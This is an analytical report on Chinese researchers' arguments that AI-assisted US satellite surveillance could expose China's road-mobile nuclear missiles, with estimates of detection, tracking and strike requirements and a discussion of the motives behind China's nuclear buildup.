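# Chinese analysts on AI-enabled US surveillance and the survival of China's nuclear deterrent

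## Why does China's nuclear deterrent depend on missiles that are hard to find?

China's nuclear deterrent depends on adversaries expecting that some Chinese missiles would survive a nuclear attack and strike back. Trucks carry many of these missiles, and they are safe only while an adversary does not know where they are. Chinese researchers, among them Li Bin and Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argue that American surveillance could expose the trucks. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds to this concern because it could speed up the search through satellite and radar data.

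*Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. *Counterforce* means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces, with nuclear or conventional weapons. *Damage limitation* is the broader aim of reducing the retaliation an opponent could inflict, by destroying its weapons first or intercepting them in flight. The American scholars Glaser and Fetter (2016) define it as the US ability to "reduce meaningfully" the damage China could do to the US homeland in an all-out retaliatory attack, which need not mean reducing it to zero. Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, count any American gain in damage limitation as a loss to China's deterrent. Counterforce depends on *ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), the sensors and analysis that militaries use to find and follow targets.

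China also has a policy of *no first use*: it promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". A state that keeps such a promise fires only after an enemy has already hit it, so weapons that would not survive the first blow are of little use to it. (The promise may have an exception. Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons if someone attacks its nuclear forces with conventional ones.)

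### China's forces in 2026

China does not publish the size of its arsenal. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) use satellite images, military parades and government reports to estimate that it has about 620 warheads. They assign roughly 600 of these to forces already in service, as the table shows, and the rest to launchers China is still fielding.

| Force | Launchers | Warheads | How it should survive |
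|---|---|---|---|
| New silos for solid-fuel intercontinental missiles | 320 | 150 | Number and hardness |
| Older type of silo, for liquid-fuel DF-5 missiles | 23 | 71 | Hardness |
| Road-mobile intercontinental missiles (DF-31A, DF-31AG, DF-41) | 132 | 188 | Moving and hiding |
| Submarine-launched missiles (JL-3) | 72, on 6 submarines | 72 | Hiding at sea |
| Road-mobile intermediate-range missiles (DF-26) | 300 | 100 | Moving and hiding |
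| Bombers (H-6N) | 20 | 20 | Shelter in tunnels |

The silos are the newest part of the force and the easiest to see. China began building three fields of them in its northern deserts in 2020: 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. The silos are about three kilometres apart, so an attacker would have to aim at each one separately. They are also beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. It is unclear how many hold missiles. The Pentagon says more than 100, while Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no sign of widespread loading. An attacker who was also unsure might have to use warheads on empty silos. But a silo cannot move, so a missile inside one can escape an accurate strike only if China fires it before the strike lands. Doing so after detecting an incoming attack is known as *launch on warning*.

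A road-mobile launcher is a truck that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. China has about 132 for intercontinental missiles: 104 for the DF-31A and DF-31AG, and 28 for the larger DF-41. The previous edition of the estimate, *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025), gave figures that add up to 124. Neither total includes the DF-61 launcher, which China first showed at a parade in September 2025 and whose numbers are unknown. The 132 launchers account for 188 of the roughly 410 warheads on China's land-based intercontinental missiles, or nearly half.

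China's submarines are not yet good enough to be an alternative to road-mobile missiles, although the ocean hides things better than a road does. Wu (2011), in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, judged the Type 094 submarine noisy and vulnerable even in shallow waters. Navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. Li and Wu trace part of the problem to the boat's large missile hump and its flood openings, and they cite a 2009 US naval intelligence chart that ranked the Type 094 as louder than a Soviet missile submarine of the Cold War. To reach the open Pacific, Chinese submarines must also pass through a few straits between islands that the United States and its allies control, where seabed sensors can pick up even quiet boats.

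China's later Type 094 submarines are probably quieter than the earlier ones, and the JL-3 missile can reach the north-western United States from China's northern waters, so the submarines do not have to pass through the straits to get within range. But the missile cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, next to the fleet's main base on Hainan Island. The submarines are also not always at sea. On 8 March 2026, satellite images showed all six submarines in the fleet, four at the Hainan base and two at a shipyard.

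### First-strike uncertainty

*Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013) explains why a small force with these weaknesses might deter an attacker, even though it should not by the standards that American and Soviet planners applied to each other in the Cold War. Wu's explanation rests on *first-strike uncertainty*, the probability that a country that strikes first will suffer nuclear retaliation anyway. He took the term from the political scientist Devin Hagerty, who had used it about India and Pakistan. On this view, China can deter an attack without being sure it could retaliate, as long as the attacker is unsure of having destroyed all of its nuclear weapons.

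Wu contrasts this with *assured retaliation*, for which he sets a severe test. The attack comes out of the blue, with no early warning and with forces at their everyday level of alert, and some weapons must still survive and be fired. He sees four ways to pass:

- build so many weapons that the fate of any single one does not matter;
- keep at least one very quiet submarine on patrol at all times;
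- keep missiles in silos ready for launch on warning, and accept the danger of a false alarm;
- keep mobile missiles moving at random all the time.

China did none of these in 2013. Its new silos and growing number of early-warning satellites have since brought it closer to the first and the third.

The trucks fall short of the test because they do not keep moving. Wu used Chinese media reports to work out how the mobile units operate. In peacetime the missiles sit in underground facilities. When tension rises they disperse to concealed sites, and on a launch order they drive to a launch site and fire. Alternatively, they stay underground during an attack and come out afterwards. An attacker who struck without warning could therefore aim at the garrisons, or collapse the tunnel entrances and trap the missiles inside. Wu also notes that a launcher travels with other vehicles, which makes it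 easier to spot, and that the missiles of that time could fire only from sites that crews had surveyed in advance. A unit of the older DF-21, for example, had six trucks for functions such as power, aiming and fire control. The DF-31AG, in service since 2018, handles rough ground better.

Still, mobile missiles have proved hard to find in practice. Wu cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition flew 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles but produced no evidence that it had destroyed a single mobile launcher. He criticises Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argued in 2006 that the United States could disarm China, for assuming perfect intelligence. He also thinks the opposite camp is too relaxed, because a little uncertainty about whether a first strike would succeed may not be enough to deter one. He adapts the Cold War strategists' question "how much is enough?" to ask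 how uncertain an attacker must be.

Wu gives no percentage and draws on history instead. China tested its first bomb in 1964, but the Soviet Union was still willing to threaten it with nuclear attack in 1969. In an earlier abstract of *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu concluded that the uncertainty had been too low that year. Moscow and Washington began to credit China with some ability to retaliate only in the mid-1970s, after it deployed the DF-3, an intermediate-range missile. Wu thinks this convinced them because China could now deliver a warhead and had some mobility and concealment. China's own leaders were not convinced until later, when their missile troops could launch independently.

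China's reliance on concealment explains why surveillance worries Chinese analysts so much. Under American and Soviet arms control, each side told the other where its missiles were and promised not to obstruct the other's satellites. Wu holds that the same openness would undermine deterrence for a weaker country, because the attacker's ignorance protects its weapons. His definition also implies that better sensors could weaken deterrence without working perfectly, because American leaders might wrongly come to believe that they could find every launcher.

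In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange. Such models generally use the number and accuracy of the attacker's warheads and the number, hardness and concealment of the targets to estimate what the victim would have left to fire. Wu modeled a Soviet strike on China in 1984 and American strikes in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate "has been and remains far from assured". Since Chinese leaders lived with that for decades, he infers that their standard for an effective deterrent is very low.

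The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Nobody attacked China in those years, which fits the idea that a small chance of retaliation deters, but fits equally well the idea that nobody had a strong reason to attack. Kristensen and colleagues think even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because its launchers are in tunnels across vast mountain areas. Much of the disagreement is over what each side means by retaliation. The test of assured retaliation allows China no time to prepare, whereas Kristensen and colleagues say an attack would probably follow a period of tension, which would give China time to get ready and fit its warheads, nearly all of which it stores apart from the launchers.

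Wu is less alarmed than this finding might suggest. In a February 2019 talk at an American weapons laboratory, summarised in the Center for Global Security Research's *Merits of Uncertainty* (2019), he attributed the weakness of China's position as much to choice as to limited means. He said China trusted in the taboo against nuclear use and put political control of the weapons ahead of their survivability. Given China's economic and technical capacity, he judged it "highly unlikely" that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level. That is a low bar, because 2010 was one of the years in which his model showed retaliation to be far from assured. The forecast also depends on China continuing to improve its forces. According to the Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, an abstract for a Harvard talk of the same title, American advances in counterforce and missile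 defence mean that China probably has to do so, in quality and if necessary in number, just to stay where it is.

### Why missile defence makes tracking more dangerous

A missile that survives the first strike must still get past American defences. The United States keeps a few dozen ground-based interceptors, mainly in Alaska and California, which destroy warheads in space by colliding with them. It says they are meant for countries such as North Korea, and they would do little against China's whole arsenal. The long-standing Chinese worry is about a first strike and missile defences combined. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2009) summarised a paper in which Li Bin and a co-author, Nie, argued that a massive first strike, together with even the defences that existed at the time, could make Chinese leaders doubt their ability to retaliate.

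Li and Wu estimate that the American system has 44 to 64 interceptors, and they assume that the defender fires four at each incoming warhead to be reasonably sure of a hit. At that rate, 64 interceptors can engage 16 warheads. That is a tiny share of 620 warheads, but it may be a large share of those that survive a first strike.

Suppose that China had only its 132 road-mobile intercontinental launchers, with one warhead on each, and that every engagement succeeded. The number of warheads that arrive is then

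132 × (1 − share destroyed) − 16,

or zero if that comes out negative. If the first strike destroys 80% of the launchers, about 26 survive and 10 warheads get through. If it destroys 90%, about 13 survive and none get through. Ten percentage points of extra success on the ground halve the number of survivors, yet they take the retaliation from ten nuclear explosions to nothing. The tipping point lies at about 88%.

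These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not forecast a war. They exclude silos and submarines, which would add to the retaliation. They also include only one warhead per DF-41, which can carry up to three. If each carried three, a 90% strike spread evenly would leave about 19 warheads, and 3 would get through. With one warhead each but 44 interceptors instead of 64, the defender could engage only 11 of the 13 surviving warheads, and 2 would get through.

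Perfect interception is the assumption that most favors the defense. If each interceptor had an even chance of hitting, independent of the others, four fired at the same warhead would all miss one time in sixteen. With four fired at each of 13 warheads, at least one warhead would more likely than not reach its target.

Decoys help the attacked country too. A missile can release light balloons that look like warheads to a radar, and a defender who cannot tell them apart must shoot at everything. If each of the 13 real warheads had one convincing decoy, 16 engagements would on average stop 8 warheads and let 5 through. Li and Wu warn that this advantage may shrink. A cheap decoy needs to resemble a warhead only from the front, where American radars used to be. The radar of the THAAD missile defence system, which the United States and South Korea agreed in 2016 to deploy in South Korea, would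 see Chinese warheads from behind as they flew towards America. China could disguise the back as well, at extra cost.

Li and Wu conclude that American damage limitation depends more on intelligence than on the number of American warheads. They compare 5,244 American warheads with 500 Chinese ones, the estimates when they wrote, and argue that changing either total by half would matter little because the United States would still have more than enough warheads for every target it could locate. This argument is weaker for the hundreds of new silos, since each uses up at least one attacking warhead, but it holds for the truck-mounted launchers. In the example above, the United States would have to find and destroy at least 116 of the 132 launchers before the defences could stop everything else.

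## How could AI help the United States find mobile missiles, and how well would it work?

To destroy 116 of China's 132 road-mobile intercontinental launchers, the United States would have to locate nearly all of them at about the same time. Li and Wu note that darkness and cloud can hide a truck from optical and infrared satellites. They are concerned about radar, which works at night and through cloud.

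Li and Wu have in mind a radar called a *ground moving target indicator*, or GMTI. It sends radio pulses to the ground and measures the frequency of the echoes. A truck moving towards the radar or away from it shifts that frequency slightly (the Doppler effect), so a computer can remove the unshifted echoes from stationary objects and leave only moving vehicles. Aircraft have carried GMTI radars for decades, but Li and Wu leave aircraft aside because, unlike satellites, they might have to enter Chinese airspace and get past Chinese air defences. That is also a reason to doubt that drones could hunt launchers deep inside China.

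The design that Li and Wu describe dates from the 2000s. About twenty satellites would orbit about 1,000 kilometres up. Each could detect a vehicle the size of a missile truck from up to 2,800 kilometres away and follow it for more than ten minutes before handing it over to the next. The United States never deployed this system, but Chinese researchers continued to follow the idea. In *An Investigation of China*, Li and Nie (2009) already listed space-based radar among the American programmes that put pressure on China. Li and Wu warn that China's mobile missiles will be at risk of exposure if the United States succeeds in deploying such radars.

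They say little about AI, mentioning it in connection with unmanned vessels that hunt submarines and in a closing list of technologies that deserve attention. Chinese military researchers express the fear of AI more clearly. Chris Buckley of The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and published his findings on 23 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) summarises the review in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reporting that these researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster.

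Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut the time it takes to make a nuclear decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Their figure is a projection rather than a measurement of any American system, and it covers the time needed to make a decision, not the time needed to find a mobile missile launcher.

### Detecting a moving truck

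To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker must detect a vehicle, recognise it as a launcher, track it continuously, pass its position to a weapon and hit it before it has moved too far. The launcher survives if any step fails. AI could help with every step, but it helps most with sorting through data and least with overcoming physical limits.

Much of the difficulty of detecting mobile missiles is physical. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) estimates that optical satellites can observe the ground only about 30% of the time over land, because they need daylight and fairly clear skies. A radar satellite can work at any hour, but it is much farther from a missile truck than an aircraft is, so it needs more power or a larger antenna. It also travels so fast that its own motion shifts the frequency of the echoes from everything below, and the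 truck's movement adds only a tiny fraction to that shift. Separating the two takes a lot of computing, but Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has detected passenger vehicles moving at just 8 km/h.

Cost held the technology back for years. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that designing and building a system of 21 large radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion. Even under the most optimistic assumptions, the system could have observed fairly fast-moving targets only 40% to 67% of the time. Satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds 85-kilogram radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. These take detailed pictures of the ground, but each covers it roughly 100 times more slowly than the large radars in the 2007 study would have. Fetter and Sankaran nevertheless think that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites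 could persistently monitor the Earth's surface.

The United States is now building a network on that scale. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, has hundreds in orbit. In a 2026 press release, the NRO listed GMTI among the missions that its network of many satellites "supports", but that term is ambiguous. In August 2025 the Space Force told Breaking Defense (2025) that satellites due for launch within a year could "enable" GMTI but were not built for it. Everstine reported in *U.S. Space Force, NRO To Field Space-Based GMTI In 2027* that the Space Force and the NRO expected to field the capability that year.

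On 31 July 2026 the Space Force activated a squadron to track moving targets from space. Ayre (2026), in *Space Delta 7 Activates 77th Surveillance Squadron*, describes continuous, real-time surveillance by hundreds of satellites as a future capability. Breaking Defense's *Space Force programs supporting Golden Dome see big FY27 budget boost* reports a 2027 request of $1.02 billion to buy ground moving target indicator (GMTI) satellites, up from the $154 million Congress provided in 2026, and another $1.06 billion for research on tracking moving targets. The technical details are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how small or slow a target the satellites could detect, or how often a satellite would be in the right place.

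A network of this size produces far more data than human analysts could examine. AI can search the data for vehicles and direct another satellite to look more closely. It cannot find a truck that produced no radar echo. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li Bin (2007) showed how often that might happen by modelling the use of 21 radar satellites to follow trucks that carry the DF-31, an early version of China's road-mobile intercontinental missile.

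When a radar satellite is low in the sky, buildings and hills block its view. Li calculated that to detect a truck driving three metres from a row of three-storey buildings, the satellite has to be at least 51 degrees above the horizon. Above 70 degrees, strong echoes from the ground directly below overwhelm the radar. Because the range of useful angles is so narrow, Li put the chance of detection at less than one in four. The chance was slightly more than one in four on a road beside hills with 45-degree slopes, and close to zero under trees.

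More satellites would improve these odds, as Li recognised, though not by much if the truck were under trees. If four satellites at different angles each had an independent one-in-four chance of detecting the truck, at least one would detect it about 68% of the time.

Li also considered covering the truck to make it harder for radar to detect. A cover with flat, slightly tilted sides would reflect most of the pulses away from the satellite. Radar cross-section measures how strongly an object reflects radar. Li started with a truck whose cross-section is 10 square metres, for which 21 satellites are enough. If the cover reduced this to 2 square metres, the United States would need 50 satellites for the same coverage. It would need 200 at 0.2 square metres and 2,139 at the theoretical limit of 0.01 square metres. Li concluded that China could defeat the system with fairly simple measures and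 that the competition did not favour the United States.

That conclusion has weakened because it depended partly on satellites being too expensive to build by the hundred. It still holds in part, because Li's totals refer to satellites with large, powerful radars, and two hundred small satellites would be less capable than the two hundred he describes.

### Telling a launcher from other trucks

GMTI shows that something is moving but not what it is. To identify it, the United States would need a detailed image or some other clue, such as radio signals. AI can help most with this identification. Developers train image-recognition software on many labelled pictures until it can sort new ones correctly, which it can then do much faster than people can.

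Because launchers are rare, even accurate software could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose all 132 launchers are on the road with a million ordinary trucks, and the software recognises 99% of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other trucks. It would flag about 131 launchers and 1,000 ordinary trucks, so only about one alarm in nine would be real.

A second look would help greatly if its errors were independent of the first look's errors. With the same error rates, it would leave one false alarm and about 129 launchers, more than the 116 that the attacker had to destroy in the earlier example. But errors are rarely independent. A fuel tanker that looks like a launcher in one picture will probably look like one in the next, and China could build decoys to fool both looks. Using a different type of sensor for the second look makes decoys less likely to work, because they must then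 match the launcher in more than appearance.

The result also depends on how many vehicles the software has to sort. Fetter and Sankaran say that a false-alarm rate of 0.01% could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This is much worse than the example above, despite the lower error rate, because it implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher instead of about 7,600. An attacker who could limit the search to roads near known missile bases would have far fewer vehicles to sort.

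Real software may also be less accurate than its operators think, and this false confidence is arguably worse for deterrence than the errors themselves. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force experiment with a program trained to recognise a surface-to-surface missile on data taken at an oblique angle. When the Air Force tested it on several missiles from almost directly above, it was right 25% of the time but reported a success rate of 90%.

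That experiment became public in 2021, and image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so 25% is a poor guide to how a current system would score. Unfamiliar conditions remain a harder problem. China has little reason to display its wartime disguises in peacetime, so the United States would lack the pictures it needed to train and test its software. It could learn from its mistakes during a long conventional war, but a disarming nuclear strike would not give it that chance. Fetter and Sankaran recall that American Patriot missile defences failed in 1991 because incoming missiles broke up and the debris confused the tracking software, which needed eleven modifications before it worked.

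An opponent can also exploit weaknesses in the software. Researchers have found that changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misidentify an image. The same change often fools other networks, and its designer does not need to know how the target software works. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 proposed defences against such attacks. Most of these tests used computer-generated images, although some researchers altered real objects such as stop signs. Fooling a network with a truck photographed from orbit is probably harder.

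A simple disguise might be enough to hide a launcher. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher looked like a common lorry. Fetter and Sankaran judge that even the sharpest satellite pictures could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. Li estimated from photographs that the DF-31's truck was about 18 metres long and 2.5 metres wide and weighed nearly 56 tonnes when loaded, close to the normal limits for articulated lorries in China. A box-shaped cover might therefore make it look like a freight lorry, as well as weakening its radar echo. The larger DF-41 would be harder to disguise, and the vehicles travelling with either launcher could reveal it.

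AI can also help China hide its missiles. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that it could generate fake radio traffic that is hard to distinguish from real traffic, and that China could afford hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

### Keeping track through gaps

Identifying a launcher is of little use if the satellites then lose track of it. A truck travelling at 60 km/h that disappears for ten minutes can be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was last detected, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is about 11,300 square kilometres. The truck has to stay on roads most of the way, which shrinks the search considerably. At the average road density that Li used, 0.17 kilometres of road per square kilometre, the search would cover about 53 kilometres of road after ten minutes and about 1,900 after an hour.

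GMTI radar loses a truck whenever it stops. It also loses a moving truck that crosses the radar's line of sight at a right angle, because the truck is then getting neither closer nor farther away. Li calculated that a truck driving at 20 km/h could then go undetected for 36 to 100 seconds and travel 200 to 560 metres. The radar would pick it up again on an empty road, but at a busy junction it might not be able to distinguish the truck from other vehicles.

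AI could reduce this problem. Software can predict where a truck is likely to reappear, compare its size and speed with those of nearby vehicles, and combine radar with photographs and radio signals. Around 2000, designers of American space radar planned something similar. When a truck reached a junction, the system would follow a predicted track along every road leading out of it. But the number of possible routes grows quickly. With three ways out of each junction, a truck that passes through five junctions could have taken any of 243 routes.

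Tunnels produce longer gaps in tracking. A radar satellite cannot follow a truck underground, and China could send several vehicles into a tunnel and bring out decoys first. Jamming the radar would also interrupt tracking, although heavy jamming during a crisis might suggest that China was moving something important. These measures do not have to work every time. If each launcher had a 95% chance of remaining under observation through each hour, and the hours were independent, only about 29% of launchers would still be under observation after a day.

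### Hitting the truck before it moves

Even with perfect tracking, a missile takes time to reach its target. Fetter and Sankaran give flight times of 20 to 40 minutes for land- and submarine-based ballistic missiles, and of hours for cruise missiles. Suppose the satellites lose a truck just as American leaders start to consider a strike, and the missile takes 20 minutes to arrive. If the decision takes 15 minutes, the truck has 35 minutes to move and can be anywhere within about 3,850 square kilometres. If the decision takes the projected 90 seconds, the area is about 1,450 square kilometres. Cutting decision time by 90% shrinks the area by only about 60%, because the missile's flight time stays the same.

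The attacker could instead fire enough warheads to cover everywhere the truck might have gone. Li calculated that this would take eight warheads if they arrived from a submarine after a short flight of 14 minutes. In that time, a truck driving at 40 km/h travels about nine kilometres, and a circle of that radius contains about 45 kilometres of road. A 100-kiloton warhead destroys a truck within about 2.9 kilometres, so each one covers about 5.8 kilometres of road. If the roads are so dense that the attacker must cover the whole circle, it needs 16 warheads.

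Li applied these figures to a force of about 20 launchers, the size he expected China to have. The table applies the same figures to the 132 launchers in service in 2026.

| Speed of truck | Warheads per launcher | For 20 launchers | For 132 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2–4 | 40–80 | 264–528 |
| 40 km/h | 8–16 | 160–320 | 1,056–2,112 |
| 90 km/h | 40–80 | 800–1,600 | 5,280–10,560 |

In 2007 Li concluded that the United States had enough warheads to destroy every launcher it had located, even if the launchers moved at the highest speed he considered, which he thought would be technically challenging for such a truck. That is no longer true, because the United States has around 1,800 deployed warheads, Stanciuc reports, and would need some of them for China's silos. Li and Wu's claim that the number of warheads matters much less than intelligence is right if the attacker knows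 where the launchers are when the warheads land, but the number still matters if the launchers can keep moving while the warheads are in flight.

Updating the missile's target during flight would avoid this expense. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the United States has chosen not to equip its nuclear missiles to receive such updates because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Its ballistic missile warheads also cannot manoeuvre once they separate, about ten minutes after launch. The United States would need large numbers of new long-range weapons to make full use of real-time tracking.

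Launchers are much easier to destroy before they disperse from their peacetime bases, since an attacker may already know roughly where many of them are. Fetter and Sankaran warn that if satellites detected preparations to disperse, American leaders might see an opportunity to strike before the launchers left, even if the satellites could not track them continuously.

AI is well suited to this kind of warning. The US military has tested software that searches many sources for patterns, such as signs of troops gathering near a border, and has funded research into detecting North Korean preparations to launch missiles. Noticing unusual activity at a known base should be easier than finding one truck among a million, because analysts can compare new images with earlier ones of the same place and do not need to identify every vehicle correctly. China could make the signs harder to read by moving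 launchers regularly, so that departures look routine. Li recommended moving a few launchers at a time in peacetime, without their warheads and preferably under cloud cover, and then hiding them at new sites.

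## Does fear of surveillance explain China's nuclear buildup?

China can respond to American surveillance by hiding its launchers better or by building more missiles. Its arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620 in 2026, but the government does not admit to a change of policy. In a November 2025 white paper, it repeated that it keeps its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security".

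Outsiders therefore have to infer why the arsenal is growing. Some analysts think China wants to be sure that enough missiles would survive an American attack. Others think China's leader, Xi Jinping, wants a larger arsenal mainly for its political effect on Washington. Many American officials believe China wants to match the United States or to coerce other countries. After China tested a missile over the Pacific in July 2026, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) described China's motives as uncertain.

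### The case for survivability

*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) argues that China has always sized its nuclear force against the country its leaders saw as the main threat. Hui Zhang, a Beijing-trained physicist at Harvard's Belfer Center, draws largely on Chinese-language sources. In 1965 China planned four types of missile to use against both superpowers. After border clashes in 1969, the Soviet Union became the main enemy and Mao Zedong opened relations with the United States. In the 1980s, once China could hit back at Soviet cities, its leaders judged the force sufficient and stopped producing material for warheads. They had almost no means of retaliating against the United States, but it was then nearly an ally.

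According to Zhang, Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011. China's existing nuclear force now had to survive American counterforce strikes and get past American missile defences, and Chinese leaders concluded that it could not reliably do so. They decided the size of a new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. On this account, China's nuclear requirements could rise sharply even if American technology improved slowly, because American weapons mattered far more once the United States was the likely attacker.

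In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned that American capabilities might push China to expand its nuclear forces or adopt launch on warning. China has since expanded those forces and, according to the Pentagon, begun to build a launch-on-warning capability.

But surveillance is only one of the threats Chinese experts see to China's deterrent, and it does not seem to be the main one. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, Li Bin writes that Chinese security experts are "most alarmed" by missile defence. He lists American efforts to monitor mobile missiles from space and to hunt Chinese submarines as further threats. Zhao and Stefanovich (2023), in *Missile Defense and the Strategic Relationship*, also report that China sees missile defence as a greater potential threat to its deterrent than other American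 capabilities. Better tracking would, however, make those defences more effective.

Li also describes how China responded to better surveillance in the past. In the 1980s it relied on "quantitative ambiguity", keeping the size of its arsenal secret. As American detection improved, this secrecy was no longer enough, and China developed mobile missiles on land and at sea. For a long time, then, it responded to surveillance by making its missiles harder to find, without building hundreds more.

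### The case for politics

Tong Zhao, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepts in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) that American surveillance is improving, especially from space, and could make Chinese weapons more vulnerable. But he doubts that this or any other technical development is the main cause of the buildup. He gives four reasons.

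One objection is that American capabilities improved gradually, while China's expansion was sudden. In 1983 the United States announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences partly in space, and in 2002 it withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences. China did not greatly enlarge its arsenal after either event. According to Zhang's history, Beijing was more worried about Moscow in 1983, which could explain its response then. The response in 2002 is harder to explain, because the Soviet Union no longer existed. Zhang's dates imply that Beijing did not yet regard the United States as its main adversary, but that was a political judgement, so his explanation also depends partly on politics.

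Zhao also argues that silos are a poor answer to missile defence. China could have spent the money on manoeuvrable missiles, better decoys or launches from directions that American radars do not cover well. Russia, which shares the concern about missile defence, chose new kinds of delivery system, although it already had a large arsenal and a treaty limited the size of that arsenal. Zhao grants, however, that large numbers of silos may help prevent a disarming first strike. The surveillance explanation concerns that danger, so Zhao's argument about missile defence does not count against it. China may also be pursuing the alternatives. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) cites a US intelligence projection that by 2035 China will have 60 nuclear weapons that travel part of the way around the Earth in orbit. Such weapons could approach the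 United States from unexpected directions.

Zhao also cites the surprise of Chinese experts. Shortly before foreign researchers discovered the silo fields, senior specialists, some of them in the military, were still arguing that China's deterrent was largely credible and needed only modest improvements. Zhao infers that the order for a rapid buildup came from the top. Their surprise is persuasive evidence of who made the decision, but less persuasive evidence of why. Zhao (2026) writes in *The Bomb is Back* that the state excludes many of its nuclear experts from its deliberations. In 2019 Fu Cong, the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, stated confidently that launch on warning would be incompatible with no first use, apparently unaware that China was pursuing launch on warning. If an official that senior was uninformed, the surprise of other experts reveals little about what military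 planners feared. For the same reason, published warnings by university scholars such as Li and Wu are weak evidence of what motivated Xi.

Finally, Zhao points to Beijing's response when the silos became public. State media dismissed them as windmills, and officials later said that China was modernising its arsenal for "reliability and safety reasons". Zhao argues that if American threats had been the main cause, Beijing would have had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington. But saying so would also have meant admitting that its missiles were vulnerable. The denial also fits poorly with Zhao's own explanation, since an arsenal meant to impress an opponent has to be seen. He answers that Beijing wanted to deflect criticism and buy time, and was confident American intelligence would notice the buildup anyway.

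The evidence for Zhao's view comes mainly from Xi's words and actions. In 2012 Xi told missile commanders that nuclear weapons had a constant role in political, diplomatic and military struggles, in that order. He praised Russia for putting its nuclear forces first even while its economy declined. In December 2015 he raised the missile force to a full military service, the Rocket Force, and told it to strengthen "strategic counterbalance capabilities". Zhao takes that phrase to mean an arsenal that would make the United States more cautious towards China in general. He thinks Xi expected American hostility to grow as China caught up, and began preparing early.

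Relations with the United States then worsened, and Chinese leaders at times saw a threat to the survival of their political system. In March 2021 Xi told the military to "accelerate" its work on strategic deterrence. The word "accelerate" did not appear in the plan the government had just published. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) similarly argued that technical worries had long justified gradual modernisation, and that what had changed was the leaders' priorities.

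In his 2026 writing, Zhao argues that Beijing believes weakness invites American pressure. He notes that China invested in new non-nuclear strategic weapons after American-led forces bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a Chinese and an American military aircraft collided in 2001, although no particular military weakness had caused either crisis. In Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2026), Zhao adds that American interventions in Venezuela and Iran have strengthened this belief. Beijing also sees Washington's more cautious handling of Taiwan since Donald Trump returned to office as a sign that the buildup is working. Zhao also writes that China's military had wanted larger and faster-reacting nuclear forces for decades, and that Xi removed the constraints earlier leaders had imposed.

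Speeches are imperfect evidence, because a leader addressing missile troops is likely to praise missiles whatever his reasons for acquiring them. The 2021 speech also came after China began the silo fields in 2020, so Xi's instruction may have sped up the buildup but did not start it.

Zhang and Zhao both treat 2015 and 2016 as important years and trace the buildup to Beijing's view of the United States as a rival. They disagree about whether Chinese leaders chiefly wanted the missiles to secure a reliable ability to retaliate or to change how Washington treats China. These aims overlap, since an arsenal that the United States could easily destroy would give China little political leverage.

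### The case for parity or coercion

American officials increasingly describe the buildup as a move towards parity, an arsenal about as large as the US one. Schneider, a former Pentagon official who thinks Washington underestimates China, collects their statements. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, told a United Nations disarmament conference in February 2026 that China might reach parity "within the next four or five years". Trump had also spoken of five years.

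Based on published figures, China is unlikely to reach nuclear parity with the United States within five years. To match the roughly 1,800 warheads that the United States has deployed, China would need about 1,180 more, or 236 a year. It added about 47 a year between 2019 and 2026. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which implies adding roughly 100 a year. Zhao counts about 3,700 operational American warheads in all, and matching that total would take much longer.

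Schneider believes the true figures are higher. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that warhead production had slowed, which he finds implausible because China is loading new silos and expanding the factories that make warhead components. His objection is reasonable, and missiles that carry several warheads each could raise the total quickly. But he attributes the Pentagon's estimate to Chinese disinformation, "deep state" analysis or both, and offers no direct evidence of either.

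A country can also want parity without being close to it. Zhao thinks China now has the resources to pursue parity if it chooses, while Zhang considers parity impossible. *Raising the minimum* (Goldstein 2022) describes the buildup as a significant "recalibration" of China's traditional policy of minimum deterrence.

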